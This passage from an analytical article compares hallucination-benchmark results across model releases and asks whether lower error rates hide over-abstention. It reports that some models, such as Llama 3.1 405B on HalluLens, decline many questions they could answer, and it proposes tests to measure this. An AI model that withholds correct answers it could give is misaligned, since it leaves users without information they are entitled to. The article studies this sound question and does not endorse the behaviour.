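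If confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, we can estimate how good a filter on the earlier model would have to be to match the later model's results. Matching GPT-5.1 by filtering GPT-5 would take an AUROC of about 0.77, and matching the MiMo update would take about 0.69. Both are in or near the range of 0.70 to 0.85 found in most of the earlier studies that Yona and colleagues collected. GLM-5 would need about 0.88, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 0.93.

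GLM-5 may seem more selective than it is because it also had more knowledge than GLM-4.7. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) attributes its lower hallucination rate to more frequent abstention. However, GLM-5 also has 744 billion parameters, compared with 355 billion for GLM-4.7, and its developer, Z.AI, increased the training data from 23 to 28.5 trillion tokens. Accuracy on this test rises strongly with model size, while the hallucination rate does not, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GLM-5 could therefore probably have answered more questions correctly than GLM-4.7, but it answered fewer correctly, so the 2.4-point fall in accuracy probably understates how many correct answers it withheld.

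The two Gemini models are a better match. *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means its training data contain little or nothing from after that date. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives the same cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, its predecessor. The shared cutoff makes a large difference in stored facts less likely, but Google hasn't disclosed how it trained either model.

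With an AUROC of 0.85, removing the same share of Gemini 3 Pro's errors would have lowered accuracy by about 3 points, not 0.65. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be unusually good at judging its own answers, or it may have withheld several points' worth of correct answers while recalling others that Gemini 3 Pro had missed. Each model answered the 6,000 questions only once, so the 0.65-point difference could also easily be noise. If the true loss was 2 points, removing that share of errors would require an AUROC of about 0.88.

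These results indicate that developers have greatly reduced wrong answers in released models with only a small net fall in correct ones, at least on difficult questions. But over-abstention may have removed more correct answers than the net fall shows, because gains elsewhere can offset the loss.

### High accuracy with little abstention

A developer can also release a model that answers almost every question. Jackson and colleagues report that in April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, 57%, and a net score of 20. These figures imply that it got about 37% of the questions wrong and that only 6% were unanswered or partly correct.

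Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net score of 33 in the same ranking. It gave about 2 fewer correct answers and about 15 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would score higher only if each wrong answer deducted roughly a tenth of a point or less.

GPT-5.5 couldn't necessarily have matched Gemini just by abstaining more. That depends on its risk–coverage curve, which these totals don't reveal.

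### The effect of reasoning effort

Many models let users choose how much the model reasons before answering, and this setting alone can change the results as much as a new release does. The table again uses the March 2026 figures.

| Model and change in reasoning | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, low → high | 47% → 56% | 45% → 40% | 8% → 4% |
| GPT-5.2, medium → extra high | 38% → 44% | 38% → 45% | 25% → 11% |
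| Claude Opus 4.5, none → reasoning | 41% → 46% | 45% → 32% | 15% → 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, none → max | 45% → 46% | 42% → 33% | 13% → 21% |

More reasoning raised accuracy for all four models, but its effect on abstention differed. The two Claude models abstained more and made fewer errors. GPT-5.2 abstained much less, and its wrong answers rose by slightly more than its correct ones. AbstentionBench found that longer reasoning generally reduced abstention on questions with no definite answer, but these results suggest the pattern doesn't hold for all models on recall questions.

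For Gemini 3 Pro, the higher effort setting added about 9 points of accuracy without changing the model's parameters. A much smaller improvement in recall would have been enough to hide several points of over-abstention in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Effort settings also complicate comparisons between releases that were tested differently. For example, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting made more errors than GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 was tested at a setting that allowed less reasoning.

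Some answers in these tests come from a model other than the one named in the table, because Anthropic's system sends some requests that it flags for safety to a fallback model. When Fable 5 was released, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly on scientific questions. The fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 for Fable 5, but could be either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 for Fable 5.1, so a small part of the difference between the two Fable models' results may come from their fallback models.

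### When a low hallucination rate hides refusals

A cautious model can score well on one test and poorly on another. When AA-Omniscience launched, Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, outscored larger versions of Kimi K2 because it had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 51%. But on the short questions in HalluLens, also published in 2025, it had a false-refusal rate of 56.77%, which is the share of questions with known answers that it declined to answer.

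HalluLens bases these questions on Wikipedia, which models usually see in training, and counts every refusal as a false refusal. That probably overstates over-abstention, since a model may have read a fact without being able to recall it. But a refusal rate this high on relatively accessible facts suggests the model withheld at least some answers it could have given. AA-Omniscience has harder questions, so it would be less likely to reveal this withholding.

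Averages can also hide differences between subjects. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A model that seems well balanced on average might be too cautious in one field and fabricate in another.

### What would test for over-abstention

Knowledge, reasoning, training and default instructions can all change between two releases, so comparing their totals can't isolate the effect of suppressing fabrication. A more direct test would be to ask a model for its best guess on every question it declined, as Zong and colleagues did with GPT-5 mini. Repeating each question would help separate lucky guesses from answers the model could give reliably. A tester could also take the questions an earlier model answered correctly every time and count how many its successor declines.

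AA-Omniscience runs each question once and doesn't collect these guesses, but outside researchers could. The company has published a sample of version 1.1's questions, and 86 models had nearly the same net scores on the sample as on the private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. The sample is therefore a good substitute for the full test, at least until developers start training on it.

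Some evidence already suggests that such a test would find withheld correct answers in strong models. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment with SimpleQA, telling models to guess made Claude Opus 4.5 noticeably more accurate but made little difference to the other three. Two models with similar shares of wrong answers can therefore withhold very different numbers of correct answers.
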